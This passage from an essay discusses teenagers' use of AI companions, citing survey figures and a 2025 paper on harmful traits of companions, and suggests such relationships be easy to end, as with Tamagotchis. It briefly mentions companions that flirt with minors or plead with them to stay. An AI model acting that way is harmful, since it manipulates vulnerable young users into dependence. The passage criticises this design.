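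In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas cites, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen one over a person for an important conversation. That might have been a sensible choice for a boy who can't safely tell his parents that he is gay. And 18% had used companions to practise social interactions, which could help them make friends if they then try the same things with people.

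There is a case for letting teenagers use some AI companions, but not ones that flirt with them or plead with them to stay. A companion for a 14-year-old should also be easy to give up. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out that AI relationships have no natural end, and they look to Tamagotchis, the tiny digital pets of the 1990s, for examples of how one might end. Children were upset when their Tamagotchis died of neglect, but some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved out.
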